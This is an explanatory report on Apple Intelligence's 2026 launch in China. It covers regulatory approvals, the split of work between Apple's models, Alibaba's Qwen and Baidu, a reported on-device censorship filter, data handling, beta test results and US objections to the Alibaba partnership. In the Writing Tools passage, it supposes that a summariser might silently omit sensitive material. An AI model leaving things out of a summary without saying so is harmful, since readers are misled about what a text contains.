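Apple could become the first foreign company allowed to operate a proprietary AI model in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026). Officials might have examined an American company's model more closely than a new version of Qwen.

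Samsung's registration is evidence against a large effect, because Samsung is also foreign and received its number on the same day as Apple. However, the law firm's digest reports that Samsung planned to use small on-device models from the Beijing start-up ModelBest in several of its leading phones. If these were the basis of its Chinese service, the CAC was reviewing a Chinese model in Samsung's case and an American one in Apple's. It is impossible to tell whether Apple's review took longer without knowing when each company applied.

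Apple reportedly changed its plan from using its partners' models to using one of its own, which may have added to the delay. A provider has to update its filing when its algorithms change, and a new model would presumably need new safety tests.

This explanation is hard to assess because nobody has reported when Apple changed its plan. A change before June 2025 would have had little effect on the review that followed, while one in early 2026 could account for several months of it. Gurman's remark in March 2026 that the software was ready does not settle the timing, because he may have meant the features rather than the final model.

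The trade war probably slowed the application in 2025, and the CAC's work on a new category of service probably explains more of the wait in 2026. Apple's change of model could have contributed in either year. There is too little evidence to tell how much each cause added to the 17 months from February 2025 to July 2026.

### How long did other phone makers wait?

Officially, the other six companies received their phone registrations no earlier than Apple. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) presents the decision as clearing a hurdle for foreign companies and their Chinese rivals. The others' application dates are not public, so waiting times can't be compared directly.

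Their customers, however, had not been waiting for AI features. CGTN's *The rise of AI in China* (2024) reports that Chinese brands had already put a wide range of them on their phones by the end of 2024. CGTN is a state broadcaster with a promotional tone, but the basic point is not in dispute. MacRumors noted in July 2026 that Apple was catching up with Chinese competitors that had offered such features for much longer.

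These companies could start earlier because much of their AI ran on remote servers, as phones still had limited computing power, memory and cooling. The CAC already had a procedure for registering the models on those servers, so phone makers could sell AI features for two years before the agency cleared their phone-specific services. *人工智能手机产业研究报告* (2025), a Chinese industry study, reports that people in the business called 2024 the "first year" of the AI phone.

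Samsung took a similar route when it launched the Galaxy S24 in China in January 2024, with Baidu's Ernie model running several of the AI features. Apple had not yet released Apple Intelligence anywhere. Samsung's launch showed that a foreign phone maker could offer generative AI in China by using a local partner's model.

Apple might therefore have reached the market sooner with a simpler product built around Qwen or another Chinese model, though it would have been less like Apple Intelligence elsewhere. Reuters' account suggests that the company considered something close to this. At least part of Apple's longer wait probably resulted from what it wanted to offer, but Samsung also launched before the 2025 trade war and under easier conditions.

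### Tim Cook's diplomacy

Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive and by then its executive chairman, travelled to China in October 2026. On 13 October, China Daily covered his visit to an Apple centre for app developers in Beijing. On 15 October, he said in an interview in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had approval for the Chinese market. He expected a test version by the end of the month, but it came out on 4 November.

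The CAC registered the service in July and the permits date from 29 September, so nothing Cook discussed with officials during his October trip could have led to either decision. MIIT published the permit records the day before Cook's interview. At most, the trip might have affected when the ministry published them, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Cook had also tried diplomacy in October 2025, while he was still chief executive. He met Li Lecheng, the MIIT minister, and promised to increase Apple's investment in China. The meeting may have improved relations, but the CAC didn't register Apple Intelligence until almost nine months later, and MIIT didn't issue the permits until nearly a year after the meeting.

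## What did Apple and Alibaba have to build for China, and what was left out?

In the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, Apple's models run most features, Alibaba's Qwen handles harder questions and longer writing tasks, and Baidu provides image search. Apple and Alibaba also reportedly built a filter to keep answers within Chinese rules. Developers have been able to try the visible parts since November 2026, so it is fairly clear how those work. There is much less evidence about the filter and which servers Apple uses.

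### Apple's own models

According to Constantin's account of Apple's October announcement, the features run on Apple's own models. 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a hands-on test by a Chinese technology site, reports that Clean Up, Live Translation and basic rewriting all run on the phone. Live Translation requires a language pack of about 2 gigabytes for each language. The first beta was a 12-gigabyte download.

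These features need several models because repairing a photograph and translating a phone call are different tasks. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model, which reads and writes text, for China with Alibaba's support. According to ChinaTechNews, Reuters had three sources for the report. TechNode's *Apple reportedly trains China-specific AI model with Alibaba’s help* (2026) describes the model as an addition to the earlier plan to use Qwen, not a replacement.

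A language model would most naturally handle rewriting, proofreading and summaries, but this is a guess. Apple had given no details of the model or its role in the announced features when Hüber wrote about them in *Qwen-Chatbot* the day before the beta. China Daily describes the service that the CAC registered in July as on-device, which suggests that some version of the model runs on the phone.

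It is also unclear what Alibaba's "support" consisted of. Alibaba could have supplied Chinese text, rented out computing power or helped test the model against Chinese rules. It could also have let Apple train the model on answers from Alibaba's Qwen, a method called distillation. The phrase "Apple's own models" therefore describes who owns and operates them, but doesn't rule out a large contribution from Alibaba.

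Apple had good reasons to train a separate model. China's safety tests also penalise unnecessary refusals, so just blocking answers from a model trained for other countries would be a poor way to pass them. Apple also said in January 2026 that its next generation of models would use Google's Gemini, according to ChinaTechNews, and Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China.

### Where Qwen comes in

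Siri can pass Qwen questions that need broader knowledge. In Writing Tools, "Compose with Qwen" produces text and images from a prompt. In Visual Intelligence, "Ask Qwen" gives information about whatever is in front of the camera.

爱范儿's *连夜实测 iPhone 国行 AI，亮点和槽点都在这了* (2026), an earlier overnight test, shows how the camera function works. Holding down the camera button brings up Ask, Translate and Search. With Ask, which uses Qwen, a user can point the phone at an English menu, for example, and ask which dishes suit someone who doesn't eat seafood.

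Siri can also send users to Alibaba's Qwen app. When the tester asked about the price of a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai, Siri showed Qwen's answer with a link to the app. DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* (2026), a summary of the same test, says that users can go on to shop, send parcels or plan a trip there. The app connects to services such as Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and the courier SF Express.

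The iPhone's network access permit names Tongyi Wanxiang as well as Qwen, possibly because Tongyi Wanxiang generates the pictures that users request through "Compose with Qwen". Neither company has confirmed this.

### Does Qwen "power" Apple Intelligence?

Many reports say that Alibaba's Qwen model powers Apple's AI in China. China Daily's headline uses the phrase "Qwen-powered", and Xinhua cites Wang Xiaojie's description of Alibaba's model as a "backbone". The full headline of The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* goes further, saying that Apple "handed the brain to Alibaba".

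The beta does not support these descriptions. Most of the features 爱范儿 tested belong to Apple:

| Function | Whose technology | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Apple | On the phone |
| Live Translation | Apple | On the phone |
| Basic rewriting and proofreading | Apple | On the phone |
| Mail and notification summaries | Apple | Probably on the phone |
| Harder questions to Siri | Alibaba | Alibaba's servers |
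| "Compose with Qwen" | Alibaba | Alibaba's servers |
| "Ask" in Visual Intelligence | Alibaba | Alibaba's servers |
| "Search" in Visual Intelligence | Baidu, by default | Presumably Baidu's servers |

Users can also leave Qwen switched off, so it is not the backbone of Apple's AI in China. Without it, they would lose the functions marked "Alibaba" in the table but could still remove a stranger from a photo or translate a call.

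On the public evidence, "Qwen-powered" accurately describes only part of Apple Intelligence in China. Wang may have been thinking of the most noticeable functions, and the description is fair for open-ended questions. 爱范儿 writes that Apple's models and Qwen jointly form the base of the Chinese version. If Apple trained its Chinese model on Qwen's answers, Alibaba's influence would also extend to features that don't send requests to Qwen.

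### Baidu's part

Baidu's clearest role is in the Search option of Visual Intelligence. A user points the camera at something and gets similar pictures from Baidu's image search. The version that appeared by mistake in March 2026 reportedly used Google for this, so Apple seems to have switched to Baidu by November.

Baidu is only the default search option. 爱范儿 found that Dewu, an installed shopping app, also appeared as an option and showed similar items for sale. Guitar Wiz, an app for looking up guitar chords, appeared as an option too. The site concluded that Apple had probably opened the function to any developer who adapts an app for it.

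Baidu's work on Siri is less clear. In July, TechNode (2026) reported that Baidu was developing an AI search service for Apple Intelligence and improving Siri for Chinese users. Constantin, relaying Bloomberg in October, wrote that Baidu handles search and "some Siri features", without naming them. In 爱范儿's tests, Siri's answers to harder questions came from Qwen. Baidu may supply web results for simpler questions, which would be consistent with the reported permits not including a Baidu model.

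*苹果智能入华，阿里百度赢麻* (2026), an article by the Chinese business publication 字母榜, says Qwen does about 65% of the work and Baidu about 35%. It credits the numbers to unnamed foreign media and doesn't explain how anyone measured them. They can't describe Apple Intelligence as a whole, because they add up to 100% and leave nothing for Apple's own models. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* says the companies had not revealed how they would divide the work.

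### The content filter

Bloomberg first reported the filter in February 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025), Alibaba was building an on-device system to "analyze and modify" Apple's models. BGR later wrote that Alibaba's job was to "censor and filter AI output" to meet government requirements.

These descriptions could refer to different techniques. An output filter leaves the model unchanged. Another program checks the model's answer for forbidden material, and the phone then shows, changes or withholds the answer. Modifying the model, through further training or standing instructions hidden from the user, changes what it writes.

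A company can quickly add a newly sensitive news event to a filter's list without changing the model. A retrained model may be better at telling a forbidden question from a harmless one that uses the same words, but it takes longer to prepare and every phone has to download it. Apple could use both methods. It may also have built some of the restrictions into its Chinese model during training, which would leave less for Alibaba's system to do than in the early 2025 plan.

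In October 2026 Bloomberg gave a different description, relayed by Constantin, in which the safeguards built with Alibaba include a filter that lets the government approve continuing updates to the models. "Filter" is an odd word for this, since checking a sentence is a different task from approving new software.

The simplest interpretation is that this is the approval Apple needs before it can update its models in China, in which case officials would not be involved when somebody used the phone. Another possibility is that officials approve changes to the list of blocked subjects, which would give them closer control over everyday answers. Constantin's wording fits the first interpretation better because it refers to updates to the models. Her account doesn't suggest that officials can read users' requests or alter a model themselves.

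MacDailyNews reported in December that iPhones sold in mainland China, whose model numbers end in CH/A, download a "local security mechanism" for filtering content. This fits the planned on-device system, but the site cites no source. The mechanism it describes also can't be the whole arrangement, because some phones bought abroad will get the Chinese version and would presumably need the same filter.

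The evidence for the filter comes only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and from reports that give no source. China Daily's and Xinhua's accounts of the companies' October announcements do not mention a filter. Some kind of control is still very likely, because Apple had to satisfy China's content rules with a model that can answer without contacting a server.

### Two requests, step by step

爱范儿 asked Siri to plan a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan. Siri could not do this alone, so the phone showed a prompt requesting permission to use Qwen, with a notice that this required signing in to a Qwen account. After the tester agreed, a plan appeared in seven or eight seconds. If a user refuses, Siri gives no answer.

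Now suppose the same user asks Siri what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing. China heavily censors the subject. The table shows how the system handles both questions.

| Step | Travel plan | Question about 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri needs help from Qwen | Documented in 爱范儿's test | Unknown; Siri may refuse immediately |
| A filter on the phone checks the question | Unknown | Unknown |
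| The phone asks permission to use Qwen | Documented by Apple and in the test | Likely, if nothing has blocked the question |
| Alibaba's servers receive the question | Documented | Likely, if the user agrees |
| Qwen responds | Documented | Unknown, but Chinese rules make a refusal likely |
| A filter on the phone checks the response | Reported for Apple's models, unknown for Qwen | Reported for Apple's models, unknown for Qwen |
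| The user sees the result | Documented: a short travel plan | Unknown |

Apple would not need any new technology for Qwen to refuse a request, because Alibaba already runs Qwen as a public service in China and has to control the model's answers there.

Requests that never reach Alibaba are harder to block. If someone selected a paragraph about the killings and asked Writing Tools for a summary, Apple's model on the phone would write it, so Alibaba's servers could not block it. Only the model's training or a filter on the phone could, which is probably why Apple needed a filter.

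It is unclear whether Writing Tools would refuse, produce an ordinary summary or leave out the sensitive part. The last would be the most troubling, because a reader who relied on the summary might not notice the omission. The same problem could arise with summaries of emails and notifications. 爱范儿 tried Writing Tools on an office message about a late document, which doesn't show how it handles sensitive text.

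### Where the data go

Work done by the on-device model stays on the phone. According to China Daily, Apple says it will ask users' permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image. Alibaba therefore receives at least what a user agrees to send. It doesn't need the other photos or messages on the phone, though a single PDF can contain a lot of private information.

Alibaba has promised not to train its models on the requests or the answers. In August, Apple published a similar condition in a guide for Mac users on its Chinese support site. MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) reports that the guide barred Alibaba from using submitted material for training. Reuters spotted the page on 8 August, and Apple removed it less than a day later.

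The promise not to train on requests is more credible because the two companies agree on it, but Alibaba could still keep a request for some time, check it for illegal content or hand it to the authorities without breaking that promise. The reports of the announcement don't say how long Alibaba keeps requests.

爱范儿's tester had to sign in before using Qwen, and China Daily says users can sign in through Apple or with an existing Qwen account. Apple's ChatGPT extension did not require an account when it launched. Chinese law requires online services to verify users' identities, usually through a phone number, so Alibaba may be able to connect a question with a named person. Apple could limit this by hiding some details when users sign in through its own system, but it is unclear whether it does.

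Information about Private Cloud Compute in China is conflicting or incomplete. These Apple servers handle heavier requests in other countries. MacDailyNews states, again without giving a source, that requests in China go to local servers instead. This may be true only in the limited sense that requests to Qwen go to Alibaba's servers, just as requests to ChatGPT elsewhere go to OpenAI's. Neither chatbot runs on Private Cloud Compute.

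An important unresolved question is where Apple's own models run when a task is too heavy for the phone. Apple might use Private Cloud Compute, run separate servers in China or limit the features that use these models to what the phone can do. 爱范儿 describes processing only on the phone and in Qwen's cloud, which fits the last option but doesn't prove it.

Local servers would also fit Apple's earlier choices. A state-owned company in Guizhou province has operated iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for mainland customers since 2018. But iCloud is a different service, and a Chinese partner's servers might not protect data as well as Private Cloud Compute.

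Users may be able to investigate this themselves. Trying a feature in flight mode would show whether it needs a server, though not whose server it uses. iPhone owners in other countries can also export a log of the requests their phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute. If Apple keeps that function in the Chinese version, the log could answer the question.

### What the first release includes and omits

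The December release also includes less publicized features. 凤凰网 lists natural-language search and automatically made "memory" films in Photos, suggested replies and priority messages in Mail, and a Focus mode that reduces interruptions. Users can also get summaries of recorded phone calls and of audio in Notes. Face-to-face translation works with AirPods Pro 2 and later models, and with the noise-cancelling AirPods 4.

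Most of these features date from the first generation of Apple Intelligence. The main omissions are as follows:

| What is missing | Reported reason |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | Regulatory requirements, according to Apple |
| Image Playground | Chinese rules, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Some text generation in some apps | Chinese rules, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Photo expansion, upgraded Genmoji and newer camera functions | No separate reason reported; part of the 2026 generation |
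| The separate Siri app | No reason reported |
| iPad, Mac and Vision Pro versions | Apple is waiting for the necessary approvals |

When Apple introduced Siri AI in June, it attributed the assistant's delay in China to regulatory hurdles, as TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026) reported. Siri AI also depends on Google's Gemini models, which Apple would probably need to replace for China. Test versions outside the mainland already support traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to 爱范儿, so language is not the main obstacle. Constantin writes that Apple executives are not optimistic about a mainland release soon.

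Chinese users can create new emoji with Genmoji and images with "Compose with Qwen", so Constantin's statement that "image generation is out" is too broad to explain why Image Playground was omitted. The restriction may apply only to Image Playground, which can produce a much wider range of pictures than Genmoji. With Qwen, Alibaba provides the pictures and may carry more of the responsibility for them.

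Bloomberg's report also listed Visual Intelligence in the camera among the missing features, yet 爱范儿 used it through the camera button. Bloomberg probably meant the newer version that Apple introduced in 2026. It is less clear which apps have limits on text generation. 爱范儿 could open Writing Tools in the messaging app WeChat and in two workplace apps, Feishu and DingTalk, so the limits don't rule out all third-party apps.

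Missing approvals convincingly explain why iPads and Macs were left out in October, when Apple's registration covered only iPhones. They are a weaker explanation after November, when the Shanghai authorities added tablets and laptops. The withdrawn guide also suggests that the Mac version was well advanced by August, since it included instructions to install macOS 26.6 and sign in to Qwen. Apple may still need other permissions, or may want to start with iPhones.

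### Which phones get the Chinese version?

The features require an iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max, or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards, including the iPhone Air and the folding iPhone Duo. Owners must set both the phone and Siri to English or simplified Chinese.

According to Xinhua, the Qwen service is available on compatible iPhones bought in China. It also works on compatible iPhones bought elsewhere if the phone is in China and its Apple Account is set to China. An American iPhone in Shanghai therefore needs a Chinese account to get the service.

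Phones bought in mainland China apparently keep the Chinese version even if their owners travel or change accounts, according to Dobler (2026) in *Apple Intelligence in China*. MacDailyNews says the same about use abroad. This is stricter than an ordinary regional setting. A Chinese student who takes one of these iPhones to London would still have Qwen instead of ChatGPT, and presumably the filter as well.

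Apple had used the same rules to keep Apple Intelligence off these phones before the launch. A February reply to 天运288 (2026) in *appleintelligence怎么哪里打开*, a thread on Apple's Chinese user forum, set out the rules and said that people who already owned a compatible phone could activate the features when they launched, without buying a new one.

Under the early plan, as BGR relayed it, the Chinese requirements applied only to devices bought in China, and phones bought abroad could keep the original Apple Intelligence. The final rules also cover phones bought abroad if they are in China and use a Chinese account.

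### What testers found in the November beta

爱范儿 gave a mixed review and liked Live Translation best. In everyday conversation, the delay was under a second and the translations were accurate enough for people to talk comfortably.

Clean Up worked well when the unwanted object was far from the camera, had a clear outline and stood against a plain background. It did worse on large areas of grass and cobblestones, where it left a blurred patch. In the overnight test it removed a bicycle from beside some flowers but left unnatural edges on the petals.

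Siri improved less. When the overnight tester asked for a 7:00 alarm and changed it to 8:30 in the same sentence, Siri understood the correction. But in the later test, it still could not handle two separate tasks in one request. 爱范儿 considered Siri much the same as before for controlling the phone.

Qwen produced a travel plan quickly, but it gave so little detail about hotels and sights that the tester called it a rough outline, far worse than the Qwen app's answer. Apple or Alibaba may have chosen shorter answers to suit Siri, or the phone may use a different version of Qwen. Users who want a full answer may still prefer Alibaba's app.

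Writing Tools was convenient because it worked almost anywhere users could enter text, but its Chinese was less impressive. The tester gave it a blunt message asking a colleague for an overdue proposal, and even the "friendly" setting produced stiff wording. Call summaries, a separate feature, worked better. The overnight tester tried them on a mock phone call in which two people kept changing their dinner plans, and found that the summary made the useful details clear.

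The Photos app also sometimes crashed, and an iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably warm at normal room temperature. The overnight tester could not find natural-language photo search or memory films. The likely reason, according to the later article, is that the phone first has to index the owner's material, which can take a day or two. Notification summaries also need this indexing.

These are one publication's impressions of the first beta, without a controlled comparison with the American version or rival Chinese phones. Apple has since released more test versions, which may have fixed the crashes and overheating, but it left the missing Siri AI abilities out of this release on purpose.

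## Why did officials in Washington object to the partnership?

On 17 May 2025, The New York Times reported that the White House and the House select committee on China had been examining Apple's deal with Alibaba. Officials feared the deal would improve Chinese AI, give censored chatbots a wider audience and leave Apple more exposed to Beijing's laws. The US government later accused Alibaba of helping China's military and copying American AI models. As of 8 December 2026, no known measure against Alibaba bars Apple from offering Qwen in China.

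### What officials asked Apple

The newspaper's sources were three people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump Administration is Concerned by Deal to Put Alibaba's AI on iPhones*, a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat. Officials directly asked Apple's executives what commitments the company was making under Chinese law, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s AI partnership with Alibaba raises alarms in Washington*, and what data would go to Alibaba, according to Mezha's *US lawmakers concerned about Apple deal with China's Alibaba*. AppleInsider's *US officials concerned over Apple's AI partnership plans in China* adds that they asked whether Chinese companies would gain access to advanced AI models.

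Apple's executives and lobbyists attended several meetings, but their answers did not satisfy the White House, according to heise online's *Apple's AI cooperation in China*. Mezha reports that most of the questions went unanswered. What Apple said in the meetings is not public. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) notes that Apple, Alibaba and the White House did not comment to the newspaper. At that point Apple had not acknowledged the partnership. Apple publicly answered one of the questions more than a year later, in a short-lived guide telling Mac users that Alibaba could not train its models on what they submitted.

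### What they feared

US officials' concern about Chinese AI was partly about data. A developer can improve a chatbot by studying what people ask and where the answers fail, and iPhone owners would give Alibaba a lot of this material. Officials also increasingly saw AI as a military tool that could control fleets of drones or coordinate attacks, according to heise online. The partnership could help the Chinese military only indirectly, if data from Apple's users made Qwen better in general and the military then used the improved model.

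Officials also worried that Apple would help spread chatbots that avoid subjects the Chinese Communist Party forbids. The partnership would require Apple to follow Chinese rules on censorship and data sharing in a new part of its business. AppleInsider put China's share of Apple's sales at about 20%, so Beijing already had considerable influence over the company.

Only one official seems to have criticised the deal on the record at the time. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called Alibaba "a poster child for the Chinese Communist Party's military-civil fusion strategy", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *US officials warn Apple's iPhone AI deal with Alibaba*. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of making civilian companies and research useful to the armed forces. Krishnamoorthi also warned that Alibaba could collect data to refine its models while Apple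 turned "a blind eye" to the rights of its Chinese customers.

He also used the phrase "extremely disturbing", but reports differ on what he was describing. 9to5Mac applies it to the deal, while MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025) applies it more narrowly to the lack of transparency about the agreement.

The other named critic was Greg Allen, who worked on AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said the two countries were in an AI race and "we just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster". This objection would apply even if Alibaba didn't misuse anyone's data, because money, new users and experience of working with Apple would also help the company.

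Republicans also distrusted Alibaba. That same month, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China committee, called for US stock exchanges to remove the company. In September 2025 he and Krishnamoorthi, by then the committee's senior Democrat, wrote a letter with the leaders of another House committee about Alibaba's role in the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Protecting U.S. Infrastructure* (2025). Alibaba is a partner of the International Olympic Committee.

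The most serious threat to Apple's plan in May 2025 was a possible blacklist. MacRumors reported that the administration had discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar them from doing business with American companies. Defence and intelligence officials were also examining Alibaba's ties to the Chinese military.

Apple had given in to this kind of pressure before, when it dropped a deal with the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, as TechRadar's *Apple-Alibaba deal raises concerns over data access with US lawmakers* noted. But Apple could buy memory chips from companies outside China, whereas it could not turn to OpenAI for a chatbot in mainland China.

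### The White House memo of November 2025

In mid-November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo, containing declassified top-secret intelligence, which alleged that Alibaba provided technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) reports that the memo also accused Alibaba of giving the authorities and the People's Liberation Army customer data, including IP addresses, wifi information and payment records.

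Alibaba was also accused of passing on software vulnerabilities that the army could use in cyberattacks, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). If true, this would be far more serious than anything officials had said publicly about the Apple deal.

The newspaper could not verify the claims. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo didn't specify what the Chinese military was supposedly targeting. It was also unclear whether Washington planned to respond, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*.

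Alibaba told AFP that the report was "completely false". It also questioned the motives behind the anonymous leak and called it a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China (Free Malaysia Today, *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports*, 2025). The leak came about two weeks after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the deal. The timing might explain why somebody leaked the memo, but it has no bearing on whether the intelligence was right.

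Moolenaar treated the allegations as established. He said that Alibaba "has no choice but to give up sensitive data on its customers", because Chinese companies have to obey Chinese law. His argument plausibly describes what Beijing could demand, but it isn't evidence that Alibaba did what the memo describes. It would also apply to Baidu, Tencent or any other Chinese partner Apple might have chosen.

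The research firm Trivium China (2025) connected the memo with Washington's growing concern about the spread of Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Several large American technology companies had used Qwen, and Trivium asked whether the US government was looking for a reason to act against developers like Alibaba. It gave no evidence that the concern had led to the memo.

### The Pentagon's list

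The 1260H list, named after a section of the US defence law for 2021, identifies "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The definition can include a company that sells nothing to the Chinese armed forces. Affiliation with certain government bodies can be enough, according to *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm WilmerHale.

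The Pentagon took several months to add Alibaba to its list. In late November 2025, Bloomberg reported that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, had told lawmakers in a letter of 7 October that Alibaba belonged on it. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon sent the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a new version that included Alibaba, and then withdrew it. The National (2026) reported that the Pentagon gave no explanation and declined to comment. Trump was due to visit Beijing two months later.

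The Pentagon listed Alibaba on 8 June 2026, a few weeks after Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing. The administration may have waited to avoid a quarrel before the meeting, though it has not said so. The February and June versions of the list were nearly the same. The main difference was that the June version kept two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which the February version appeared to remove.

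Baidu was added to the list the same day, so both of Apple's Chinese AI partners are now on it. Tencent had been listed since 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

#### The Pentagon's reasons and Alibaba's reply

The Pentagon's public reasons for listing Alibaba as a Chinese military company were much milder than the allegations in the White House memo. The Pentagon said Alibaba was "indirectly affiliated" with the agency that oversees China's state assets (Liao and Bacic, 2026, *Why Did the U.S. Label Alibaba as a Chinese Military Company?*). It also called Alibaba a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with MIIT, the ministry that licenses phones in China.

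Apple also deals with MIIT, so ordinary contact with the ministry would be a poor reason to call a company military. The Pentagon may know of a closer connection. Liao and Bacic, writing for the research firm Kharon, suggested that one of Alibaba's joint ventures was a clue to such a connection.

Alibaba said that it was not a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", as quoted in WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. It sued the Defense Department later in June. According to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, a Reuters story, its main arguments were that the Pentagon's findings had "no basis in fact or law", that no board member had any military affiliation, and that it built its products for retail, logistics and business computing.

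In the complaint, Alibaba also called the decision arbitrary and said it cast a shadow over "every US relationship the company maintains", according to NDTV's *Alibaba Sues US For Being Linked To Chinese Military*. Those relationships presumably include the one with Apple, but there is no public sign that the listing changed the terms of their deal.

Alibaba's description of its products doesn't fully answer the Pentagon, because a retail company could still meet the legal definition through its affiliations. In court, it matters more whether Alibaba has those affiliations and how broadly the word "affiliated" can be read.

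#### The lawsuit so far

Alibaba has won an injunction against one consequence of the listing. US law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that use the same lobbyists as a listed Chinese firm. Alibaba dismissed dozens of lobbyists in Washington after the June decision, according to an unnamed source in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

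On 5 July, Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily ordered the Pentagon not to apply the lobbying rule to Alibaba (Fortune, 2026). On 26 October, the federal court in San Jose, California, granted a preliminary injunction that blocks the rule for Alibaba while the case continues, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Alibaba can again hire lobbyists who also work for American defence companies, but it remains on the list.

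The outcome of the wider case is uncertain. On 27 November, McCarthy (2026) wrote in the National Review opinion article *Alibaba’s U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect* that the courts were highly unlikely to overturn the listing. The government has an advantage because judges generally defer to federal agencies in such cases. As late as June, WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of the list.

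That record looked weaker by the autumn. In August the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction against its listing. An appeals court also told a lower court to reconsider the case of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, finding merit in its argument that the unclassified records did not show a contribution to China's defence industry. Alibaba's case involves different facts, but McCarthy's prediction seems too confident.

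### The distillation advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The companies were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the agencies' advisory as the US government's most detailed public account of the practice.

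To distil an American model, a developer might send it many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the technique is legitimate and widely used. Companies often use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

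The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. They also believed the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The figure covers all six companies, so it doesn't show how much Alibaba took or how much the tokens helped Qwen.

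Beijing rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry also replied, in a statement translated by Sinocism as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). When Moonshot faced a similar accusation that summer, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It is unclear whether Alibaba itself replied to the September advisory.

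If the accusation against Alibaba is correct, iPhone owners in China may soon use a chatbot trained partly on the output of American models they cannot officially use. The distillation would also strengthen the argument that Apple is rewarding a competitor of American AI companies. But evidence of distillation alone would not show what Alibaba does with iPhone users' data.

### Do any of these measures stop Apple?

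The 1260H list began as what WilmerHale calls a "name and shame" tool. Congress has since attached restrictions to it, mostly on what the Pentagon may buy. The listing imposes no formal sanctions on Alibaba and does not prohibit private American companies from working with it.

| Measure | What it does | Does it bar Apple from using Qwen in China? |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, reported in November 2025 | Makes allegations, with no legal effect of its own | No |
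| 1260H contract ban, from 30 June 2026 | Stops the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with Alibaba | No |
| 1260H product ban, from 30 June 2027 | Stops the Pentagon from buying goods or services that include Alibaba's, with an exception for components | No |
| 1260H lobbying rule | Stops the Pentagon from contracting with companies that share Alibaba's lobbyists; a court has blocked it for Alibaba | No |
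| Distillation advisory, 8 September 2026 | Warns American AI companies and recommends defences | No |

The product ban could affect Apple if the Pentagon wanted iPhones with Alibaba's AI, but it probably won't affect ordinary American iPhones, because only the Chinese version includes Qwen. An unnamed source told Baptista and Chen that the ban would completely remove Chinese products from defence contractors' supply chains. WilmerHale describes a narrower ban, under which the Pentagon can still buy finished products that contain components from listed companies.

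A further step could hurt Alibaba's investors. A separate law requires the president to report to Congress within two years on whether any company on the 1260H list also belongs on a Treasury Department list. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded shares of companies on the Treasury list. Even adding Alibaba to that list would not directly stop Apple from using Qwen.

The blacklist that officials reportedly discussed in May 2025 would have been much more damaging to the partnership than the 1260H listing, though some later articles treat the two as the same. The Commerce Department could restrict exports of American technology to Alibaba, or the Treasury could impose sanctions that forbid most dealings with the company. There is no sign that either department has done so.

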